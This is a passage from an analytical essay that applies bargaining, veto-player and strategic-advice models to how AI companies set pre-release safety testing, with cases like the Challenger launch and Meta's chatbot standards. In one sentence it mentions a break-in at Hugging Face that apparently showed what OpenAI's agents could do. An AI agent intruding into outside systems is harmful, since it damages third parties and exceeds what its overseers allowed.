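Allison's best-known proposition is that where you stand depends on where you sit, meaning that an official's job predicts their position. Krasner offers strong counterexamples. During the 1962 crisis the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, took a much more peaceful line than his generals, and Acheson held no office that could have predicted his position. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy and the secretary of state argued for the military. Still,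 the generals in 1962 did urge force, as their jobs would suggest, and most of the people who broke the pattern were the president's own appointees or personal advisers. If the same holds in companies, it is safer to guess the views of career security engineers from their jobs than to do so for a safety chief whom the chief executive has just hired. The ideal points in the example rest on this kind of guess, so they are least reliable for the people closest to the top.

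Krasner does concede that a president who doesn't pay attention to an issue leaves it to the departments. Bendor and Hammond cite Wilfrid Kohl's study of foreign policy under Richard Nixon, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention or had no clear preference. A flagship launch presumably gets a chief executive's full attention, while a decision to open fine-tuning on an older model may not.

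Krasner also admits that even an attentive president has trouble getting his decisions carried out. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade line from 800 miles to 500 to give Khrushchev more time to think. According to Allison, the ships probably didn't move as ordered. Likewise, a chief executive who orders a release with strict filters depends on other people to build them.

### Different aims or different beliefs

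People can argue bitterly while wanting the same thing. Bendor and Hammond complain that Allison doesn't separate disagreements about goals from disagreements about how to reach them. The members of the ExCom might all have wanted the missiles gone without a war and disagreed only about whether an air strike would achieve that.

Bendor and Hammond draw on James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, who suggested in 1959 that people with different goals will bargain, while people who share goals but hold different beliefs will examine the evidence and try to persuade one another. People who think they can show they are right have little reason to offer concessions. If persuasion fails, they may still turn to more political methods.

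In the example, either kind of conflict could produce the six-week gap between what the chief executive and the safety staff want. Even if they value harm and delay identically, the whole gap would arise if the chief executive put the chance of an accident at 1% and the safety staff put it at 3.3%. In that case, if the safety staff's evidence convinces the chief executive, both will want ten weeks and neither will have to concede anything.

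Now suppose that they all agree on 1% but the safety staff care 3.3 times as much about harm relative to delay. Sharing test results won't resolve their disagreement. If they all learn that the true figure is 2%, the chief executive moves to about 7.5 weeks and the safety staff to 13.5, still six weeks apart.

One could try to tell the two conflicts apart by watching whether disagreement shrinks once everyone has seen the same evidence, but people have reasons to disguise one as the other. Bendor and Hammond point out that an adviser whose goals differ from the president's may find it wise to pretend that they disagree only about means. A product manager who mostly wants the revenue will do better in a meeting by arguing that the evaluations exaggerate the danger. A safety researcher who would never release the model at any measured level of risk can always ask for one more test. A meeting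 that looks like a technical discussion may therefore involve a good deal of bargaining.

### Hierarchy, and too many variables

A model of politics inside a hierarchy should explain what the hierarchy does, and Bendor and Hammond find almost nothing about this in Allison's third model. They contrast it with Warner Schilling's 1962 study of the American defence budget for 1950. Schilling considered a proposal to replace the separate services with commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. The same disputes would have continued, but at different levels of the hierarchy. The dispute between the Air Force and the Navy over whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea would have moved inside a single command. The Air Force's internal dispute over how to divide money between tactical and strategic aircraft would have become a dispute between two commands. Because leaders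 at different levels care about different things, the disputes might also have been settled differently.

OpenAI's merger of safety and research is a reorganisation of this kind. The vice president they now share can settle a disagreement between researchers and safety staff, and the chief executive may never hear of it. A disagreement between the combined department and the product team still has to go higher. A list of units and their preferred release dates would be the same before and after the merger, so it would not show this possible effect.

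Bendor and Hammond's last complaint is that the bargaining model includes nearly everything: an official's position, personality, working style, old commitments and debts to other people. With so many variables, they argue, the model can't explain even the missile crisis properly. Several of its propositions also don't follow from it. One is that in a nuclear crisis an improvised group around the president will make the main decisions. That may be true, but it would be just as true if the group never bargained, so confirming it isn't evidence of bargaining.

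An analysis of the example company could go wrong in the same way. If an analyst may adjust each unit's ideal point, temperament and favours owed after seeing the release date, the model will fit any date from two to ten weeks. Bendor and Hammond would keep authority, expertise and outside political support, and drop most of the other variables.

### When outsiders give staff power

Bendor and Hammond find two reasons in the older literature why a superior may have to compromise with subordinates. Subordinates may know things that the superior doesn't, which gives them influence over which problems and options reach the top. They may also have outside supporters. American officials can take a disagreement to Congress, which has its own constitutional powers and can make the president's life difficult. The president then negotiates with officials who would have no hold over him without that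 support.

Suppose that, in the example, the head of safety threatens to resign publicly unless the company tests for longer. The chief executive would find the resignation as bad as missing the preferred date by three weeks. If the threat is believable, the chief executive will accept up to seven weeks of testing, three more than the ideal of four, even though the head of safety still has no formal power.

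But outside support doesn't always help. According to Bendor and Hammond, the president has to bargain mainly when most of the outside world is hostile and he has no supporters of his own to set against it. When outsiders are divided, he can choose his allies. Suppose the product team is also backed by investors, who would punish any release later than week four and cause the chief executive another three weeks' worth of trouble. Agreeing to seven weeks would now bring six weeks' worth of trouble, three from the unwelcome date and three from the investors, while refusing would bring only three, from the resignation. The chief executive would refuse even a demand for one extra day, so the company releases after four weeks and the head of safety leaves.

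### The evidence from AI developers

The clearest case of AI staff changing a decision by threatening to leave was about the dismissal of a chief executive, not a release. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The company couldn't easily replace these employees, and they had somewhere to go. But investors also wanted Altman back, so the staff may not have managed it alone. The staff were also supporting their chief executive against the board, whereas a worried safety team would need leverage against the chief executive.

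A small safety team can't cause a mass departure unless many colleagues would leave with it. Qi's second-hand report that companies overruled employees who asked for delays suggests that being hard to replace hasn't always been enough to win a delay.

Two state attorneys general also obtained the commitment that ties OpenAI's directors to its mission in safety decisions, according to Not For Private Gain. This could give safety staff a more receptive board. But a change to the rule about how directors decide doesn't establish that any model was released later or with better safeguards.

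OpenAI's stricter conditions for training runs in August 2026 are harder to classify. They followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and outside anger may have strengthened the safety staff's position. But the incident also gave leadership direct evidence of what OpenAI's agents could do, which may have changed the chief executive's mind without any pressure.

The other channels might have changed decisions, but the case for them is weaker. OpenAI's board committee can delay a release, so it would be a safety team's most useful ally, but the advisory group has no set procedure for appealing to it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects certain employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks, which makes a threat to go to the authorities more believable. Managers could give way because they expect a report, even if nobody files one, and outsiders would then find very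 little evidence of the threat's influence.

An open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) can show managers that a disagreement has become public. Showing that the letter affected a release would require knowing what release management had planned beforehand and whether the plan changed because of the letter. OpenAI's outside evaluators can publish what they learn. Their findings may strengthen safety staff who have already reached the same conclusion, because a chief executive can ignore an internal warning more easily than one that customers and officials are about to read.

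Investors can press for caution or for speed, because they lose money if a model causes a disaster and also if a competitor takes the market. The second loss is likely to come sooner. If investors mostly press for speed, they are the countervailing support that Bendor and Hammond describe. A chief executive caught between regulators who want caution and investors who want speed may have more freedom than either group intended.

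## How do proposal rights, vetoes and defaults change the predicted release?

A company's rules can require its chief executive to give way to staff even if nobody threatens to resign. These rules determine who writes the proposal, who must agree to it and what happens if somebody refuses. Political scientists have studied these powers in school budgets and legislatures, and their models apply to a release date with only small changes.

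### An offer that others can only accept or refuse

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that these officials often have no competitor, so residents have to choose between the proposal and a default. The law sets the default in advance, and it may be last year's budget or no money at all. The standard theory in the 1970s was that such votes produce the budget the median voter likes best, the one that as many people want to raise as want to cut. Two candidates competing for votes would both have to offer that budget, but when officials have no competitor, residents can't hold out for it because nobody will put it to a vote.

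In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer wants the largest possible budget and knows the voters' preferences. Suppose the proposer needs the support of one voter, whose ideal budget is $10 million and who dislikes a budget above that as much as one equally far below it. If the default is $8 million, she will approve anything up to $12 million. If the default is zero, she will approve up to $20 million. Lowering the default to zero therefore lets the proposer get $8 million more, even though the voter's preferences haven't changed.

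Oregon's school budget votes provide a test of this. State law let each school district spend a certain amount without a vote, based on what it had spent in 1916. Where that amount was low, a failed vote could leave the schools with almost nothing, so Romer and Rosenthal predicted higher spending in those districts. In 1987 the state raised the default to at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited proposers' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is good evidence that defaults matter in real votes, but it may not fully apply to a company, because its units meet repeatedly and can trade favours, while a district's voters decide on a single budget figure.

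### The example with product proposing

In the base example, suppose release can happen at any time from week 0 to week 12. A player accepts a proposed date if it is at least as close to their ideal point as the default is, so an indifferent player accepts. Romer and Rosenthal use the same rule for ties.

| Player | Ideal point | Accepts if the default is no release before week 12 | Accepts if the default is to ship at week 0 |
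|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 2 | Weeks 0 to 12 | Weeks 0 to 4 |
| Chief executive | 4 | Weeks 0 to 12 | Weeks 0 to 8 |
| Legal | 6 | Weeks 0 to 12 | Weeks 0 to 12 |
| Safety | 10 | Weeks 8 to 12 | Weeks 0 to 12 |

Suppose product proposes the release date, and the model is released in week 12 if there is no agreement. If only the chief executive has to agree, product proposes week 2. The chief executive would prefer week 4 but accepts, because week 2 is two weeks too early and week 12 is eight weeks too late. Letting product make the proposal therefore shortens testing by two weeks compared with letting the chief executive decide alone, even though the chief executive could refuse.

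If legal has to agree as well, the release still happens at week 2. Legal accepts this because week 2 is four weeks too early for it, while week 12 is six weeks too late. Requiring safety's consent instead of legal's moves the release to week 8. Safety considers week 12 only two weeks too late, so it refuses anything before week 8, and product has to propose that date. The release stays at week 8 if the chief executive, safety and legal must all agree.

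None of the company's four players likes week 8 best, and none has the harm weight of about 25 that the base formula gives for that week.

Now suppose that the model ships at week 0 unless the players agree on something else. Product again asks for week 2, and everybody accepts because they all prefer two weeks of testing to none. This happens no matter who else has a veto. Safety's veto is worth nothing here, because using it would cut testing from two weeks to zero. The value of a safety team's veto therefore depends on whether the model ships anyway when the team uses it.

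Safety does better under this default if it can make the proposal. The chief executive will accept a release as late as week 8 rather than ship immediately, so safety proposes week 8. If product also has to agree, the latest release safety can get is week 4.

| Who must agree, apart from the proposer | Product proposes, default week 12 | Safety proposes, default week 12 | Product proposes, default week 0 | Safety proposes, default week 0 |
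|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Chief executive and legal | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Chief executive, and safety or product (whichever isn't proposing) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| All three others | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

When only the chief executive has to agree, the proposer matters most. Replacing product with safety as the proposer moves the release by six or eight weeks, while changing the default moves it by two weeks at most. When product, the chief executive and safety all have to agree, the default matters most. Changing the default then moves the release by six weeks regardless of who proposes, while changing the proposer moves it by only two. So an analyst who knows that a company requires broad agreement should find out what happens without an agreement before asking who proposes.

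These results use plain distance. The original formula would shift the dates slightly but leave the pattern unchanged. With a week-12 default, safety's veto would lead to a release at about week 8.2. With a week-0 default, the chief executive would accept safety's proposals for a release up to about week 9.4, and product would accept them up to about week 4.4.

### Who sets the default?

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the default and the proposer can't change it. A product team, however, may be able to change the default by announcing a launch date or signing contracts with launch customers. When product, the chief executive and safety must all agree, an announcement that moves the default from week 12 to week 0 moves the release from week 8 to week 2, even though all three players keep the same formal rights and ideal points. A safety team might therefore gain more from a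 say in launch announcements than from another signature on the release form.

An announced date anywhere from week 2 to week 10 is hard to move in either direction. If the default is week 6, for example, product will refuse any later date and safety will refuse any earlier one. A company with these rules could keep a badly chosen launch date simply because its staff disagree about whether to move it earlier or later.

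A very strict default can also backfire. Romer and Rosenthal discussed a bill, intended to cut waste, that would have made Congress review federal programmes from a budget of zero every five years. Legislators unwilling to let a programme close might have accepted a larger budget than before, because an agency could threaten them with closure.

In the example, suppose a new company rule keeps an unapproved model off the market until week 14 instead of week 12. Safety now regards the default as four weeks too late, so it will accept a release at week 6. If the rule sets the default at week 16, safety will accept week 4, so the stricter rule produces an earlier release. This happens only if the safety staff dislike long delays. Staff who would be happy never to release the model lose nothing by waiting, and a strict default would strengthen their veto.

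### Can the proposer really make a final offer?

Product gets week 8 even though safety has a veto, because safety can't make a counteroffer. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. This structure looks especially doubtful inside a company, where colleagues can reject a plan one day and ask for a revised one the next.

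If safety can hold out for a better offer, the result depends on who is more patient or more stubborn, but the model still limits the range. If everybody must consent and the default is week 12, a sensible bargain must fall between week 8, the earliest date safety will accept, and week 10, the date safety likes best. If the default is week 0, it must fall between weeks 2 and 4. These ranges don't overlap, so the default has a large effect even when nobody can make a final offer.

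A proposer who can keep making new proposals sometimes does even better. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which the result of each vote becomes the default for the next proposal. The proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the first default was. The proof needs a condition on preferences that holds when legislators can choose among a rich set of policies. Repeated proposals don't help product in the example, because safety can block any change alone. Once the players had agreed on week 8, that would be the new default, and safety would refuse every earlier date.

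### When an extra veto changes nothing

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) introduced veto players as a way to compare governments that political scientists had usually sorted into pairs, such as presidential and parliamentary. He argues that change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their positions move further apart.

But a veto player whose preferences lie among those of the others has no effect on which changes are possible, as Tsebelis (2000) shows in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. He calls such a player "absorbed". When preferences lie on a single line, everyone on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the default and the proposal prefers the proposal. If the two outer players are both on that side, so is anyone between them. A middle player will therefore never refuse something that both outer players accept.

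Tsebelis gives an example from France. When the president belongs to the same majority as parliament, requiring his signature on government ordinances makes no difference. When President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he couldn't veto. A product team facing a safety veto might likewise look for a way around it, such as presenting the new model as an update to an old one if updates don't need the safety team's approval.

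With safety on the list, legal is absorbed because its ideal point of 6 lies between the chief executive's 4 and safety's 10. Removing legal's veto would therefore not change any release, whatever the default. Legal also had no effect when only product and the chief executive were involved, but it isn't absorbed there because its ideal point is outside the range from 2 to 4. It accepts week 2 only because the default of week 12 is even farther from its ideal point. If the default were week 8, the chief executive would still accept week 2, but legal would insist on at least week 4.

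The chief executive's veto is also absorbed. When product proposes and safety must agree, the chief executive's ideal point lies between theirs, so removing the chief executive's veto would not change any result. This holds only if the chief executive can do no more than approve or refuse. A chief executive who writes the proposal or overrules safety has a different kind of power. Tsebelis similarly argues that Congress has more influence over legislation than the president, because Congress writes the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. A chief executive who reviews finished launch plans may be in the same position as the president.

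Absorption is less common when a plan has more than one part, because a player is then absorbed only if their ideal plan is some blend of the other players' ideal plans. Legal's preferred date lies between the others', but legal might care far more than they do about filters that protect children. Product, the chief executive and safety could all agree to loosen those filters slightly in return for another week of testing, and legal would refuse. An analyst who compares only release dates could therefore wrongly treat legal as absorbed.

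### What would make the lawyers matter?

Suppose legal's ideal point, L, rises while everything else stays the same. Product proposes and the default is week 12, so the earliest date legal will accept is week 2L − 12. Product wants week 2, so legal delays the release only when L is above 7. Beyond that, each one-week increase in L delays the release by two weeks. The release happens in week 4 when L = 8 and in week 6 when L = 9.

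If safety also has a veto, the release date is already week 8, and legal does not change it unless L exceeds 10. At L = 11, the release moves to week 10.

Liability law, which determines when a company must pay for harm its product causes, could move L. By the base formula, legal's ideal point goes from 6 to 7 if the lawyers' harm weight rises by 22%. So if safety has no veto, legal needs only a modest increase in expected damages before it starts to delay releases. If the weight doubles, legal wants about nine and a half weeks, and the release moves from week 2 to about week 7. With a safety veto, the same doubling has no effect, because the weight would have to rise about 2.2 times before legal became stricter than safety. New liability rules should therefore change releases most at companies whose safety staff have the least power. (This assumes that only the lawyers respond. A board that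 expects to pay large damages might also replace a chief executive who likes early releases.)

Disclosure law, which makes a company publish or hand over information, could either delay a release or hasten it. If lawyers know that an outsider will read the reasons for accepting a model's remaining risks, they may ask for more tests to make those reasons convincing. But they may also worry that more tests will produce more embarrassing documents. A company that found a problem in week 5 and released in week 6 could look worse in court than one that stopped testing in week 4. A legal team with this worry has a reason to prefer an early release, or at least fewer written findings.

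Lawyers can also favour speed for commercial reasons. For example, the company may have promised a customer access by a certain date, and a delay could breach the contract. But whether an impatient legal team affects the release date depends on its powers. When product proposes against the week-12 default, legal can't make the release any earlier than week 2. When safety proposes against the week-0 default and needs the consent of legal and the chief executive, it normally gets week 8. If legal's ideal point falls to week 3, legal will veto any date after week 6, so the release happens two weeks earlier.

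Meta's legal staff approved chatbot rules that the company later disowned. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set standards for its chatbots. According to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document allowed the bots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy.

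This decision concerned how chatbots may behave rather than when to release a model, but it does involve safeguards. It isn't clear from the report what the lawyers thought of the passages, whether they could have refused, or what would have happened if they had. If the alternative was to run the chatbots with no written standards, a cautious lawyer might have accepted a flawed document. The lawyers may also have missed the worst passages while reviewing 200 pages as a package, or looked mainly for clear breaches of the law. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor quoted in the report, noted that the law on material a company's own AI produces is unsettled.

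The approvals became a problem for Meta once they were public. US Senator Hawley's letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), demanded that the company preserve its records and hand them to Congress. Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* cited the legal sign-off and pointed out that Meta had changed the rules only after Reuters made them public. Meta's lawyers now have a stronger reason to object to the next set of standards, and a reason to keep their approval out of the document.

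### Who has to prove what?

People often argue about defaults in terms of the burden of proof. If tests are inconclusive, a company that releases a model only when somebody shows it is safe will hold it back, while a company that releases unless somebody shows it is dangerous will go ahead. A well-documented argument of this kind took place on the evening of 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

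NASA managers were on a telephone conference with Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. The forecast was for a night far below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would harden the O-rings that sealed the booster joints, making them too slow to hold back hot gas. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below that temperature.

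The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, later collected testimony from the participants. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said on the call that he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's objection. That gave Thiokol an effective veto. Its managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching.

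Lund told the Commission that contractors had always had to show NASA that they were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and they couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible, because five of the seals did hold the next day. Brian Russell, another Thiokol veteran, told The Public's Radio (*40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*) that the engineers could only show that the risk had gone up a lot.

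NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, saw the default differently. The shuttle had flown 24 times under launch rules that set no minimum temperature for the joints. He thought Thiokol was proposing, on the eve of a launch, a new rule that might ground the shuttle until April. The engineers thought that launching in such cold was the departure from experience. Each side thought the other was asking for the change and so had to justify it.

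All this testimony comes from people who knew how the flight had ended and had reasons to defend themselves. Mason said that the NASA managers' remarks hardly affected his thinking, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights. But Lund's account is hard to dismiss as an excuse, since he admits that he failed to notice the reversal.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. On this reading, Thiokol still had its veto but was afraid to use it. The Commission also criticised NASA for seeming to require proof that a launch was unsafe, but that finding concerned another contractor, Rockwell, and the ice on the launch pad. Rockwell's representatives said they couldn't assure NASA that it was safe to fly. That statement would have stopped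 the launch under a rule requiring proof of safety, but NASA's managers heard no clear objection and went ahead. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, determined that the ice hadn't caused the accident, and didn't conclude that NASA had overridden a refusal.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different view after studying years of NASA's records for her 1996 book on the launch. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. She blamed what she called the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually starts treating signs of danger as acceptable. Columbia Magazine recounts that engineers had seen damaged O-rings before and applied fixes, and the shuttle kept returning safely. By January 1986, flying with imperfect seals was normal, and the engineers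 who objected didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that this flight was different.

The two readings share much of their history. The Rogers Commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk, and that Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on it six times in a row. The readings differ over why Thiokol gave way on the last evening. If the Commission is right, a contractor that didn't depend on NASA's business would probably have kept refusing. On Vaughan's reading, even an independent contractor might have given way, because the same experience could have led it to see the damage as normal.

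A similar disagreement could arise over an AI release. Suppose a developer has shipped ten models with the same unresolved warning from its safety tests, and none of them caused an accident. When a safety researcher objects to the eleventh, colleagues will ask what is different this time. If the researcher then approves the release, the minutes of that meeting might show pressure from the product team, but they would be much less likely to show how the company came to treat the warning as normal. An investigator would need the records of the ten earlier releases to learn that.

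## What changes when one unit knows more than the others?

In the bargaining examples, the players disagree about how long to test, but they all know how dangerous the model is. In a real company, the safety staff usually know more about the danger than the chief executive who decides. The chief executive has to work out how much of their advice to believe, given that safety staff tend to want more caution anyway. How much information the staff can credibly convey can change the release date, even if nobody has a veto.

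### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) restates the model in a simple numerical form. The model fits a release decision if the safety unit is the adviser and the chief executive is the decision-maker.

The risk is a number from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. Safety knows the number, while the chief executive knows only the range. The chief executive chooses a level of caution and wants it to equal the risk. Safety wants it to equal the risk plus b, which is Safety's bias. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the caution chosen and the caution that player wants. Both know b. What Safety says about the risk doesn't directly affect either player's loss, and nobody can verify it.

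If b = 0.1 and the chief executive believed every number, safety would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.6. The chief executive would expect this and subtract 0.1, so safety would report 0.7, and so on, until exact numbers soon conveyed nothing about the risk.

A cruder report can still be believable. Suppose the safety unit reports only "low" for risks below 0.3 or "high" for risks above it. After "low", the chief executive knows that the risk is between 0 and 0.3 and chooses the middle, 0.15. After "high", the range is 0.3 to 1 and the chief executive chooses 0.65.

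Safety has no reason to misuse this code. When the risk is exactly 0.3, it wants a caution of 0.4, which is equally far from the 0.15 the chief executive would choose after "low" and the 0.65 after "high". It prefers "low" at any lower risk and "high" at any higher one. A split at 0.5 would fail, because the chief executive would then choose 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". At a risk of 0.45, safety would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "high" when the true answer was "low".

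With N messages, the n-th split is at n/N − 2n(N − n)b, where b is the bias. Every split must be above zero, so the bias limits how many messages are possible.

| Safety's bias b | Messages the chief executive can believe | Splits | Caution chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.25 or more | None | None | Always 0.5 |

With b = 0.1, "low" covers less than a third of the range and "high" covers the rest. A cautious unit's reassurances are therefore fairly precise, but its alarms are vague.

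The base example fits these terms if a caution of 1 stands for twelve weeks of testing. Its formula produces a constant bias, because safety's ideal testing time stays six weeks longer than the chief executive's whatever the chance of an accident. Six weeks is a b of 0.5, twice the level at which advice becomes worthless. The chief executive could learn something from safety's unverified claims only if their ideal points were less than three weeks apart. The lawyers' ideal point is two weeks from the chief executive's, so they could still send two believable messages if they knew the risk.

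Safety loses from this too, because it can't get a true warning across. A chief executive facing a bias of 0.1 would do better to let safety choose. The average squared error is about 0.031 when the chief executive decides after hearing "low" or "high", and 0.01 when safety decides and always picks 0.1 too much. Letting safety decide is worthwhile only if the bias is below about 0.29, or three and a half weeks.

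All these figures describe the most that advice can convey. There is always another equilibrium in which the chief executive ignores the safety unit's advice, and the safety unit, knowing this, has no reason to make it informative.

### A second adviser who leans the other way

Now suppose that product also knows the risk and advises the chief executive, with a bias of −0.1. Product names a number first, and safety hears it and may object. The chief executive follows safety if it names a number at least 0.2 higher than product's, and otherwise follows product.

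Suppose the risk is 0.5, so product wants a caution of 0.4 and safety wants 0.6. If product says 0.4, safety can answer with 0.6 and get exactly what it wants, which leaves product further from its goal than if it had told the truth. If product says 0.5, safety would have to name at least 0.7 to be heard. Safety gains nothing by doing so, because 0.7 is at least as far from what it wants as 0.5 is, so it lets product's number stand. The chief executive therefore learns the exact risk even though both units are biased.

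This works for any risk below 0.8. Above that, safety's objection would have to exceed 1, and the chief executive would never choose so much caution. The average squared error still falls from 0.031 to less than 0.001.

Among other conditions, the result requires the advisers' biases to point in opposite directions. Krishna and Morgan find that a second adviser biased in the same direction adds nothing, and that the decider should listen only to the less biased one. In the example company, lawyers who knew the test results would make safety's unsupported opinion redundant.

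The last adviser to speak also can't be an extremist, which here means having a bias of 0.5 or more in either direction. Safety differs from the chief executive by six weeks, which just meets that threshold. Product differs by only two weeks, so it should speak last. The chief executive could then learn the exact risk whenever that risk warranted more than four weeks of testing. If both advisers were extremists, the chief executive would learn nothing from them.

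Both advisers must know the same facts, and this is the condition companies are most likely to miss. A product manager who hasn't read the evaluations can't tell whether the safety unit is exaggerating. A chief executive who wants the two units to check each other's claims should therefore send the product unit the full results, even though this also helps it prepare its case.

The order of speaking also matters. If both advisers report simultaneously, full revelation is an equilibrium in theory, but it fails if their information contains even slight errors. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), finds that opposed advisers may reveal everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttal. A launch meeting where each unit presents one slide gives the units less opportunity to correct each other than such a debate would.

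Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a different reason for using opposed advisers: it motivates them to look for evidence. Suppose a company can reward people only according to the decision it takes. One person who looks for arguments on both sides may find a good argument for release and a good argument for delay, which cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. That person has little reason to keep looking after finding the first argument, and some reason to hide the second. This problem doesn't arise when two people argue opposite sides and each is rewarded if their own side wins. On this view, a safety team that argues for delay and a product team that argues for release can be useful because they are partisan, as long as somebody else decides.

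### Evidence that others can check

Safety can back its opinion with test results, such as a model completing 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and the chief executive can ask someone else to repeat the test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this kind of disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie, from Crawford and Sobel's model, in which people can lie without direct penalty.

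If safety can prove what it knows, it may end up revealing everything, even if it is extremely biased. Suppose it keeps quiet whenever the risk is below 0.4. The chief executive will take silence to mean a risk of about 0.2. When the risk is 0.35, safety would rather prove 0.35 than have the chief executive assume 0.2, so it speaks. The chief executive then takes silence to mean an even lower risk, which gives safety a reason to disclose the next result down, and this continues until it is hiding nothing. A product team with alarming results also has a reason to disclose them, because the chief executive will assume the worst if it doesn't.

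The chief executive can't tell what a missing test result means without knowing whether the safety unit has a result to disclose, since the unit may have run out of time. A list of planned tests, drawn up before anyone sees the results, would make a missing result easier to interpret. OpenAI's Capabilities Report, which its Safety Advisory Group reads before a release, could partly serve this purpose if it also listed the tests that staff had planned but not finished.

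People can also choose what to test. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which participants playing researchers could use private information to select a favourable sample and so win an evaluator's approval. These participants manipulated the selection much as the theory predicted and always benefited from being able to do so, but the evaluators behaved significantly differently from the theory's predictions. A product team asked to show that a filter works could similarly choose prompts it already expects the filter to catch, and every number in its report would still be correct. The experiment studied the general problem and doesn't show how often AI developers do this.

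Units that can support their claims with checkable evidence also tend to have more influence. A product team can usually bring user numbers and sales forecasts, while a safety researcher may have only a suspicion about a danger that no test can detect yet. Decision-makers may favor the numbers even when the suspicion is right, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o despite some testers' unease. A company that demands proof for every concern will hear most about the dangers it already knows how to measure.

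### Who bothers to investigate?

A unit must acquire information before it can report it. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, adds this step to Crawford and Sobel's model by having the adviser acquire information at a cost. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask how the boss's behaviour affects a subordinate's willingness to acquire information. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

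In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and a higher probability takes more effort. A boss who succeeds picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because choosing a project blindly could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she could overrule him at any time.

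The subordinate's work affects the decision only when the boss hasn't found out for herself, which happens with probability 1 − E. If v is what he gains from getting his favourite, he works until

(1 − E)·v = the cost of a little more effort

As E rises, the left side shrinks and he investigates less. Suppose a safety researcher has an 80% chance of understanding a new danger if the chief executive never looks into it, and the marginal cost of his effort is proportional to e. If the chief executive finds out independently half the time, and follows her own view whenever she does, the researcher's chance drops to 40%. The chief executive gains control, but the chance that at least one of them understands the danger falls from 80% to 70%.

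Supervision doesn't always discourage work. Aghion and Tirole contrast their result with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking improves behaviour. Likewise, a chief executive who checks that the staff ran every required evaluation should get more complete testing. But if she regularly substitutes her own reading of the results for theirs, they have less reason to look for dangers that the required evaluations don't cover. This discouragement should be weaker for researchers who investigate out of professional duty, since the model's subordinate works only to get his own project adopted.

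A chief executive could try to solve this by promising not to interfere. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, point out that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so the promise can only be informal. Aghion and Tirole think a patient boss can earn a reputation for overruling subordinates only on matters important to her. That might protect the safety unit's decisions about usage limits on an older model. It would do little to protect its decisions about a flagship launch, where the chief executive cares most about the outcome and most needs the staff to have investigated.

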